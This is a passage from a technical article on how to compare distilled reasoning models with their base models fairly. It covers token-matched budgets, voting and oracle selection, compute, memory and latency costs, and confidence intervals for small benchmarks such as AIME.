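Under both explanations, the reasoning models have a real advantage on AIME 2025. If difficulty causes the gap, ordinary models should do about as well as reasoning models on problems that are easy but new, whereas if leakage hid the gap on MATH-500, they should do worse. The three mathematics tests can't show which explanation is right, because the easiest test is also the oldest.

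Shojaee and colleagues also cite two earlier studies as evidence that ordinary models can catch up at equal tokens, but neither study quite shows this. Yue and colleagues compared models at equal numbers of answers, and Ma and colleagues mostly compared a reasoning model with and without its reasoning trace.

### Five answers from an ordinary model

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research covered more kinds of task in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). They tested four ordinary models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) and five reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking, o1 and o3-mini). Each model usually answered every question five times.

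They then asked how close an ordinary model would come to the best reasoning model if an oracle picked the best of its five answers. The table lists these percentage scores as "any of 5". Of the less familiar tasks, SpatialMap tests spatial relations described in words, and Omni-MATH is a large set of olympiad problems. In 3SAT, the model must find values that make a logical formula true; in TSP, the shortest round trip through a set of cities; and in BA-Calendar, a meeting time that satisfies several constraints.

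| Task | Answer format | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, any of 5 | Best ordinary model, any of 5 | Best reasoning model, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 48.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Maze | Multiple choice | 45.1 | 68.3 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| SpatialMap | Multiple choice | 66.4 | 78.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Whole number | 7.3 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 78.0 |
| Omni-MATH | Open | 26.9 | 40.1 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
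| 3SAT | Open | 13.0 | 35.1 | 56.8 | 96.1 |
| TSP | Open | 10.2 | 19.6 | 38.8 | 56.4 |
| BA-Calendar | Open | 27.9 | 59.2 | 71.3 | 88.5 |

Balachandran and colleagues note that even GPT-4o comes within 3.5 and 5.5 points of the best reasoning model on GPQA and SpatialMap, respectively. They infer from the GPQA result that an ordinary model very probably produces a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's, and that simpler training could have brought it out.

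The multiple-choice format is a more likely explanation. Five random guesses among GPQA's four options include the right one with probability 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. GPT-4o's 74.2% with five answers is slightly below that, so it is not evidence of sound reasoning. GPT-4o does beat chance with one answer, scoring 48.1%, but it repeats its mistakes, so its five answers cover fewer of the options than random guesses would. The other two tasks on which ordinary models come close are also multiple choice. On the five tasks without answer options, the best ordinary model trails by 17 to 39 points.

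### From five calls to equal tokens

Balachandran and colleagues compared five answers from the ordinary model with one from the reasoning model. This didn't match tokens, because the ordinary model's answers were much shorter. For GPQA, they report token counts separately for biology, chemistry and physics. Weighting these by the number of questions in each subject gives averages of about 370 tokens per answer for GPT-4o, about 3,520 for o1 and about 7,240 for o3-mini. Matching tokens would therefore take 9 or 10 GPT-4o answers for each o1 answer, and 19 or 20 for each o3-mini answer, rather than five.

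A rough estimate of what 20 answers might have achieved on the open tasks again assumes a constant gain per doubling of the samples. On 3SAT, going from one answer to five (2.32 doublings) raised Gemini 2.0 Pro from 25.4% to 56.8%, or 13.5 points per doubling. Two more doublings, to 20 answers, would bring it to about 84%. The same calculation for each task, using the ordinary model that did best on it, gives the following estimates in percent.

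| Task | Best ordinary model, any of 20 (estimate) | Best reasoning model, one answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 78 |
| Omni-MATH | 73 | 85 |
| 3SAT | 84 | 96 |
| TSP | 55 | 56 |
| BA-Calendar | 89 | 89 |

By this estimate, the reasoning models still lead by 12 to 14 points on mathematics and logic, and the ordinary models match them on routes and meetings. The token ratio on these tasks may differ from the one on GPQA, so either side could easily be ahead where the estimate shows a tie.

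Balachandran and colleagues sampled GPT-4o well over 20 times per problem. On AIME 2025, the share of problems it solved at least once rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of calls, up to 256. On a set of 100 easy TSP problems, its score rose from 42% to 95%, almost level with o1, but this would be a comparison at equal tokens only if an o1 answer were some 256 times as long as one from GPT-4o. On 100 hard TSP problems, its score did not improve significantly.

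In another test, GPT-4o could revise its answer up to 32 times. After each wrong attempt, a second copy of the model, which had seen the correct answer, gave feedback without revealing it. This worked better than separate attempts on the easy routes but worse on AIME, where GPT-4o probably had more trouble finding the flaw in a solution.

The AIME results also bear on whether older problems leaked into training data. Llama 3.1 405B solved 64.8% of 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 at least once in five attempts, but only 10.0% of AIME 2025. The average score of o1 fell much less, from 80.2% to 73.3%. This doesn't prove leakage, because the old problems may also be easier on average. Either way, testing only on the old problems would have greatly overstated how close repeated sampling brings Llama to o1.

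### Switching reasoning on

More recent models let developers switch reasoning on or off and limit its length. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) used these controls in *ReasonLab* to separate the effect of turning reasoning on from the effect of a larger budget. They tested ten multiple-choice datasets, with one answer per question at temperature 0. The low setting allowed 1,024 reasoning tokens and the medium setting 8,192. The table gives percent accuracy for the two models that wrote no reasoning tokens when reasoning was off.

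| Model | Off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.2 |

Preet and colleagues describe the pattern as a steep step followed by a plateau. GPT-5.4 fits this description, gaining 12.2 points from the low setting and only 0.6 from the eightfold increase in its limit. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from the low setting, although it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question. Its entire 2.1-point gain came with the higher limit. The two models answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so the rows show each model's gain but not which model is better.

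The plateau is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve, because the models used only 7% to 20% of the 8,192 tokens they were allowed at the medium setting. GPT-5.4 averaged 590 tokens, so matching another model to the limit instead of to GPT-5.4's actual use would give that model about 14 times too many tokens.

The off setting also needs checking, because it may not stop a model from reasoning. With reasoning nominally off, an earlier model, GPT-5, still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each of them. Preet and colleagues therefore excluded it from their estimates of the benefit of switching reasoning on. In a distillation study, a base model with the same fault would seem to answer well without reasoning when it was actually reasoning on some of the questions.

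*ReasonLab* includes no repeated sampling, but its set-up implies that voting over direct answers would add little. Under its basic prompt, the model is supposed to give only the answer letter. If it does, temperature 0 returns its most probable letter, and a vote over many samples converges to the same letter. GPT-5.4's 61.2% would then be about what a large vote over direct answers could score, and voting could not close the 12.7-point gap to the medium setting.

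Voting can help more when the ordinary model writes out its working, because different samples can then take different routes to an answer. Even without voting, prompts that asked for step-by-step work raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over the basic prompt across eight other configurations with no reasoning mode in use. Preet and colleagues didn't try these prompts on GPT-5.4, so a different prompt might achieve part of its gain from reasoning. A fair baseline for a distilled student should also write out its working in each sample before the vote.

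### Choosing among several attempts

Some of the tasks in the Microsoft study don't need an answer key for oracle selection. On TSP, a short program can discard invalid routes, add up the distances and keep the shortest route. The program doesn't have to prove that this route is optimal, which Balachandran and colleagues note is as hard as finding an optimal route. If any of the proposed routes is optimal, the shortest valid one is too. A user could therefore obtain GPT-4o's 95% score on the easy problems by making 256 calls.

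A program can also check a proposed assignment in 3SAT, or a proposed meeting time against a list of constraints. Repeated sampling is a strong baseline on such tasks as long as the ordinary model sometimes finds a solution. On the hard TSP problems, the model almost never found one, so even a perfect checker rarely had a solution to select.

Many practical tasks have no such checker. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 150 tasks of sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes, into a hierarchy of folders. A score of 100 means full agreement with the hierarchy in the original source. For one agent, GPT-5.6 Terra running in OpenAI's Codex software, they ran every task three times with identical settings. This experiment has no ordinary model for comparison, but it shows how well three attempts by a reasoning model score when combined in different ways.

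| Method | Mean score | Change from a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Single run, average of three | 64.3 | |
| Run most similar to the other two | 64.1 | −0.2 |
| Majority vote on which records belong together | 64.8 | +0.5 |
| Best run, chosen with the reference | 68.8 | +4.5 |

The vote used three times the tokens of a single run and scored half a point higher. Higher reasoning effort used 12% more tokens, and the score changed by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7).

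The 4.5-point gain from choosing the best run follows almost directly from the variation between runs. Two runs differed by an average of 5.9 points on a given task. With three runs, the pairwise differences add up to twice the range, so the average range was 1.5 × 5.9 = 8.9 points. If the best run is about as far above the average as the worst is below it, choosing the best adds half the range, or 4.4 points. Any model with uneven results would show a similar gain under oracle selection. A good selector could add this gain, but only the half point from voting was available without one.

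Voting failed here partly because different runs made the same errors. Across the agents tested, more than half of the folders for meeting notes mixed notes from different meetings, apparently because the agents sorted by topic. Voting still added about 2 points on meeting notes, but it lowered the score on software issue threads by almost 1 point.

In the issue threads, agents often left out the layer of folders for the parent issues, and 76% of the large score changes between identical runs coincided with that layer appearing or disappearing. Using the reference to choose the best run added 5.6 points on these tasks. A selector that only checked whether the layer was missing might achieve part of that gain without knowing the correct hierarchy.

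## How to set a fair token budget

Most published tables lack some of the data needed for a token-matched comparison, but an experimenter with access to both models can collect all of it. Each choice in the comparison can change the result. For example, suppose a distilled model and its base model take a test of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and the problems within each group are equally difficult.

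| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, accuracy of one answer | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Base model, tokens per answer | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Student, accuracy of one answer | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Student, tokens per answer | 2,000 | 16,000 | 9,000 |
| Token ratio | 4 | 16 | 12 |

The usual results table would show a gain of 32.5 points. Because the budget is a total number of tokens, the overall token ratio is 9,000/750 = 12 rather than 10, the mean of 4 and 16.

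### Which base model to test

The experimenter should always test the student's parent, the exact checkpoint its training started from, because only that comparison isolates what the traces changed. The parent may be an instruction-tuned model rather than a raw checkpoint. According to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, OpenThinker-32B and s1-32B both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

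If the base model has not been instruction-tuned, its instruction-tuned version is a useful second baseline. *A Sober Look* reports scores for both baselines alongside DeepSeek's two smallest distilled models. The scores are percentages, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, raw parent | 11.3 | 5.7 | 51.7 |
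| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, sibling | 12.0 | 11.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raw parent | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, sibling | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 |

On MATH-500, the distilled 7B model scored 29.8 points higher than its base model but only 11.2 points higher than its sibling, which was trained from the same base. On AIME 2024, it led the sibling by more than it led the base model, because the sibling scored lower than the base model.

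The sibling had its own training, so its score helps a user choose a model but can't isolate the effect of training on the traces. To inform that choice, the comparison should also include a larger model trained on short answers, as in Boizard and colleagues' experiment.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared DeepSeek's six distilled models with instruction-tuned counterparts on arithmetic, logic and everyday-reasoning tasks. The distilled models averaged 90.0% and their counterparts 85.7%. If the baselines had been parent models without instruction tuning, the gap would also have reflected the ability to follow instructions. The 70B distilled model, whose counterpart was its own instruction-tuned parent, scored 96.4%, and the parent scored 95.3%.

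### Tuning on other problems

A badly chosen prompt or temperature can make a base model look much weaker than it is. When *A Sober Look* varied only the temperature, accuracy changed by up to 15 points. The paper recommends finding the best setting for each model separately. The base model's prompt and temperature should get as much tuning as the student's.

The tuning problems should come from outside both the test and the student's training data. Old AIME papers would be a poor choice for the 920-trace student, which trained on them. Tuning on the test itself favors settings that scored well by luck. On AIME 2024, the raw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If an experimenter tried ten equally good settings once each and kept the best score, that score would be too high by an average of 1.54 × 3.6 = 5.5 points, almost half of the model's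 true score.

The best temperature also depends on how the base model uses its tokens. A low temperature often suits a single answer, but at temperature 0 the samples are essentially the same, so voting adds nothing. The experimenter should therefore tune the temperature for voting at the number of samples the budget allows, and tune it separately for pass@k, which serves as the oracle bound.

### Counting every token

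The count has to include answers that hit the length limit, answers the grader couldn't read, and retries. Suppose the invented student has a limit of 32,000 tokens and reaches it without a result on a fifth of its attempts at hard problems. The other attempts average 12,000 tokens, which gives the 16,000 in the table:

0.2 × 32,000 + 0.8 × 12,000 = 16,000

If the experimenter dropped the unfinished answers, the student's accuracy on hard problems would rise from 55% to 0.55/0.8 = 69%. Over the whole test, it would seem to score 82% with 7,000 tokens instead of 75% with 9,000, and the token ratio would fall from 12 to 9.3. Dropping those answers would favor the student by both raising its score and shrinking the base model's budget.

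The count should also cover the same parts of the answer for both models. *Hán Dān Xué Bù* counted only the reasoning trace for the students but the whole answer for the instruction-tuned models. If the invented student writes a 1,500-token trace and a 500-token solution on an easy problem, this method would give a ratio of 3 instead of 4.

The same paper reports that distillation multiplies the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44. Since the students are right more often, the ratio of total tokens is slightly higher, roughly 2.44 × 90.0/85.7 = 2.6. The 920-trace student had ratios of 12 to 17 on contest mathematics, so a ratio from one kind of task can't set the budget for another. At 2.6, voting would do little for the base model, because the budget covers only two answers, and a vote over two is no better than a single answer when ties are broken at random.

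### Matching each problem as well as the average

In a hypothetical example, the student uses 2,000 tokens on an easy problem and 16,000 on a hard one, for an average of 9,000. Having the base model write twelve answers to every problem would match that average, but not the student's budget on each problem. To match both, the base model should write four answers to each easy problem and sixteen to each hard one.

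The two ways of matching give different oracle bounds. With twelve answers per problem, the base model solves practically every easy problem at least once and 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of the hard ones, for an average of 73%. With four answers per easy problem and sixteen per hard one, it solves 99.8% of the easy problems and 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of the hard ones, for an average of 78%.

The experimenter should report the vote, best-of-n and the oracle bound separately. For best-of-n, suppose a scoring model as large as the base model reads each answer once and never makes a mistake. Reading an answer takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, so scoring doubles the compute per answer and the budget covers half as many answers. For the vote, suppose the base model's errors on easy problems are all different, while on each hard problem it gives one particular wrong answer 35% of the time.

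| Method | Same number of answers to every problem | Budget matched on each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, vote | 51% | 50% |
| Base model, best-of-n with a perfect scoring model, cost included | 63% | 65% |
| Base model, oracle bound | 73% | 78% |
| Student, one answer | 75% | 75% |

The student scores above the oracle bound when the base model answers every problem the same number of times, and below it when the base model's token budget matches the student's on each problem. Answering every problem equally often wastes many of the base model's tokens on easy problems it would have solved anyway, so matching the budget on each problem is the stricter test of whether the student can do something new. Using the same number of answers for every problem is closer to what a user could do, since someone with only the base model wouldn't know in advance which problems need sixteen answers.

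The two methods would agree if a student lengthened every answer by the same factor. *Hán Dān Xué Bù* claims something close to uniform lengthening, but the 920-trace student lengthened its answers by a factor of 7 on MATH-500 and 17 on HMMT.

To match the budget on each problem, the experimenter should use the average length of several student answers to that problem. Longer answers are more often wrong, a pattern *A Sober Look* found even among answers that ended well before the limit. Using only the length of the graded answer would therefore give the base model extra samples mainly when the student had failed.

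The table also shows why the oracle bound shouldn't stand in for a real selection method. With the budget matched on each problem, the student scores 3 points below the oracle bound but 10 points above the perfect scoring model. The two comparisons differ because the oracle bound doesn't count the compute used for selection.

### Testing a range of budgets

The better model at one token budget may not be better at a much smaller or larger one, so the plot should cover budgets from the length of one base answer to the length of several student answers. At the low end, the base model will probably lead because the student can't finish its answer. At the high end, the student should also be able to use majority voting.

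With 27,000 tokens per problem, the hypothetical student can write three answers. If its wrong answers all differ, voting raises its score from 75% to 84%. The base model can write 36 answers, but its score with voting stays at about 50%, because its most common answer to a hard problem is rarely the right one. Plotting the student's score with only one answer would therefore understate its lead at this budget.

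*A Sober Look* found that s1.1-7B scored 5.7 points higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 when each model gave one answer per problem. With ten answers each and oracle selection, the lead grew to 13.5 points. On AIME 2025, the lead changed little, from 11.9 points with one answer to 10.4 with ten. These comparisons give both models the same number of answers, but the base model would get more samples if both had the same number of tokens.

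The experimenter can get the whole curve from one large set of samples. With 100 base answers per problem, they can average the voting score over many random sets of 12 to get the score for a 12-answer vote, and calculate pass@12 directly with the combinations formula.

### The extra arithmetic in a long trace

Equal token budgets give only approximately equal compute. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, a process called attention compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so each token takes more compute as the answer gets longer.

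For each token it writes, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations, plus attention. If it has L layers of width d, attention to t earlier tokens takes about 4Ldt operations. Over an answer of T tokens, t averages T/2, so attention adds the fraction

(4Ld × T/2) / 2N = LdT / N

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and 32.5 billion parameters, according to Qwen's model card. A configuration file on Hugging Face for the instruction-tuned version, which has the same architecture, gives the width as 5,120. For a 14,000-token trace, attention adds

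64 × 5,120 × 14,000 / 32.5 billion = 14%

Attention over earlier tokens adds 1.1% to the arithmetic for a 1,100-token answer, and more for a longer one. Matching token counts therefore slightly understates the compute used by a long trace. On AIME 2024, one answer from the student trained on 920 traces used as many tokens as 12.2 base-model answers, but as much arithmetic as 13.7.

This correction slightly raises the ceilings for the 920-trace student's base model. The table again rounds up the number of answers that fit in the budget. Scores are in percent.

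| Test | Base answers, equal tokens | Ceiling | Base answers, equal FLOPs | Ceiling | Student, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13 | 61.5 | 14 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 14 | 41.3 | 16 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| HMMT | 18 | 20.4 | 20 | 22.4 | 34.6 |

The student still leads on the two newer contests, and AIME 2024 remains undecided. The correction should be slightly larger than the one used here, because attention compute grows with the square of trace length, so a few very long traces add a lot. If half the traces had 7,000 tokens and half had 21,000, attention would add 18% instead of 14%.

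### When time changes the ranking

A user waiting for an answer cares more about how long it takes than how much computation it uses. The base model can write its twelve answers in parallel, while the student has to write its trace one token at a time. A GPU handling a single request spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory, and twelve parallel answers can share each load.

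*Reviser* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two diffusion language models that work on many positions in the text at once. At one setting, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B used 138 and 150 times as many FLOPs on grade-school problems but took only 7.2 and 8.4 times as long, respectively. For a base model that votes, time could also grow less than FLOPs, though the benefit would be smaller on a busy server, where requests from other users already share the loading of the model's weights.

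In *Thinking Slow, Fast*, Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment in which matching time instead of the number of samples reversed a ranking. They distilled two small instruction-tuned Llama models into Mamba, a design that keeps a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token. The Llama models were the teachers and also supplied most of the weights. The researchers did this to make generation faster, not to teach longer reasoning.

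With the same number of samples, the Mamba students solved slightly fewer problems than their parents, but they generated answers much faster. The 3B Llama model took 58.8 seconds to generate 512 answers of 512 tokens, while a student of about the same size took 11.6 seconds. At most time budgets, the students did better on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, with both oracle selection and voting. Paliotta and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on the distillation data, which made almost no difference, so the data can't explain the result.

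The students' advantage did not extend to voting accuracy at large time budgets, where Llama models of the same size did better. The timings also exclude prompt processing, and Paliotta and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisations, available only for Transformers, would have made the Llama models faster.

### When memory is scarce

A Transformer's KV cache stores data about every token the model has processed, which the model uses when processing later tokens. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 reasoning models by the total memory for weights and cache. The table gives some of the paper's figures in gigabytes, with totals added.

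| Model, 16-bit weights | Weights | Cache, one 30,000-token trace | Cache, 16 traces | Total, one trace | Total, 16 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.49 | 4.12 | 65.91 | 11.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.02 | 7.32 | 117.19 | 68.3 | 178.2 |

With either model, a vote over 16 traces uses 16 times as many tokens as one trace. Running the traces in parallel takes 6.3 times the memory of one trace with the 4B model, but only 2.6 times with the 32B model. In line with this, *Not All Bits Are Equal* found that voting was a poor use of memory for small models and a good one for larger ones, with the dividing line at about 4 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. DeepSeek's distilled models showed a similar pattern.

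A scoring model also takes up memory, even when it needs few tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in this study occupied 13.28 GB. Best-of-n with this model was consistently less memory-efficient than voting, and on small budgets it could do worse than a single trace.

If the student and base model are the same size and generate the same number of tokens, their peak cache use is about equal when the base model generates all its answers in parallel. Generating the answers one after another takes longer but needs only enough cache for one short answer. The student can't reduce its peak cache this way when it generates a single trace.

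### How uncertain a score on 30 problems is

When a model answers each of n problems once and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on a year's 30 AIME problems, that is 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%.

Several answers per problem reduce this uncertainty, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variance. V is the variance of the model's accuracy from problem to problem, W is the average variance of one answer's score on a given problem, and K is the number of answers per problem:

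standard error = √((V + W/K) / n)

If the model's accuracy on individual problems is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between problems (V) is 1/12 and the average variance within a problem (W) is 1/6. With 30 problems, going from 1 to 32 answers per problem reduces the standard error from 9.1 to 5.4 points, and more answers per problem can't bring it below 5.3. An experimenter who treated the 960 answers as independent would get 1.6 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

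Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. At temperature zero, a model that is normally right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question would always be right, and one that is normally right 40% of the time would always be wrong. In his example, this triples V, the part of the variance that extra answers to the same questions can't reduce.

Repeated runs on the same problems measure only the W part of the uncertainty, and even that can be larger than a reported gain. *A Sober Look* ran nine models 20 times with different random seeds and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but no standard deviation in its main table is above 9 points, so the range probably describes the spread between runs.

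The paper then retested several models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek's 1.5B student with reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages, given as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
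| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none of the models was significantly better than the student in this test. On AIME 2024, Open-RS2 led by 2.6 points, with a standard error of √((4.8² + 7.7²)/10) = 2.9. DeepScaleR led by 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain its gain. *A Sober Look* recommends at least ten runs on small tests. It also reports that the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 7B student varied by up to 6 points between computer clusters, so both models should run on the same hardware and software.

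### Comparing the models problem by problem

The student and the base model take the same test, so the experimenter can subtract their scores on each problem before averaging. If d_i is the student's score minus the base model's on problem i, and d̄ is the mean difference, then

standard error of d̄ = √(Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Suppose the invented pair takes a 30-problem test. The student's single answer is correct on 22 problems, and the base model's vote is correct on 15. Both are correct on 14 problems, only the student on 8, only the vote on 1, and neither on the other 7. The student leads by 7 problems, or 23.3 percentage points.

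Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 12.2 points for the difference, so the lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold. The paired calculation gives 9.2 points, which makes the lead 2.5 standard errors. Pairing helps because both models tend to do well on the same problems, so differences in difficulty partly cancel.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For a typical pair of models, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant when each model gives one answer per problem and the scores are unpaired. Pairing the scores or averaging over many answers alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

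These thresholds rely on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred problems and found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the problems, are unreliable too. When each problem is won, lost or tied, an exact sign test avoids the approximation. In the 30-problem example, the student won 8 of the 9 problems on which the models differed. A fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided 3.9% of the time, whereas the normal approximation gives 1.1%. For tests with several answers per problem, the Python library *evalci* (2026) pairs the scores by problem and treats repeated answers as a group.

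### What each result allows one to conclude

If the student's single answer beats the oracle bound, the base model might still catch up with more samples or a longer answer of its own. Shifting the base model's pass@k curve by the token ratio would show whether more samples are enough.

If the student beats the vote but not the oracle bound, distillation has still produced a useful gain, because the user has no answer key to pick out the base model's correct attempts. This is true even if distillation taught the student nothing new and only trained it to reach in one answer what the base model finds over several attempts. In the invented case with the budget matched on each problem, the base model finds the right answer to 56% of the hard problems in sixteen attempts, but the vote returns it for only 2%. The student gets 55% of them right without outside help. The gain matters less where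 answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests.

The experimenter needs a narrow confidence interval around zero to call the models equal, because a small test could find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. If the differences vary as much as in the 30-problem example, a 95% interval of ±3 points would require about 1,100 problems, with one answer from the student and one vote from the base model on each.

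The table assumes that the differences are larger than the statistical error and that both models had suitable settings.

| Student's single answer at equal tokens | Capability | Selection skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the oracle bound | The student solves problems that the base model's samples miss at this budget. | Better selection alone can't explain the lead. | The student is the better choice at this token budget, whatever scoring model is available. |
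| Above the vote, at or below the oracle bound | The result doesn't show any new capability. | The student returns right answers that the vote misses, through better selection or because it finds them more often. | The student is better without a scoring model. With one, the user should test best-of-n with its full cost. |
| Level with the vote | The result doesn't show any new capability. | The student has no measurable advantage over counting answers. | Time, memory and the cost of training decide. |
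| Below the vote | The student may still solve some problems that the base model can't, which only a comparison at larger budgets could show. | One long trace is a worse use of these tokens than a vote over short answers. | The base model is the better choice at this budget. |
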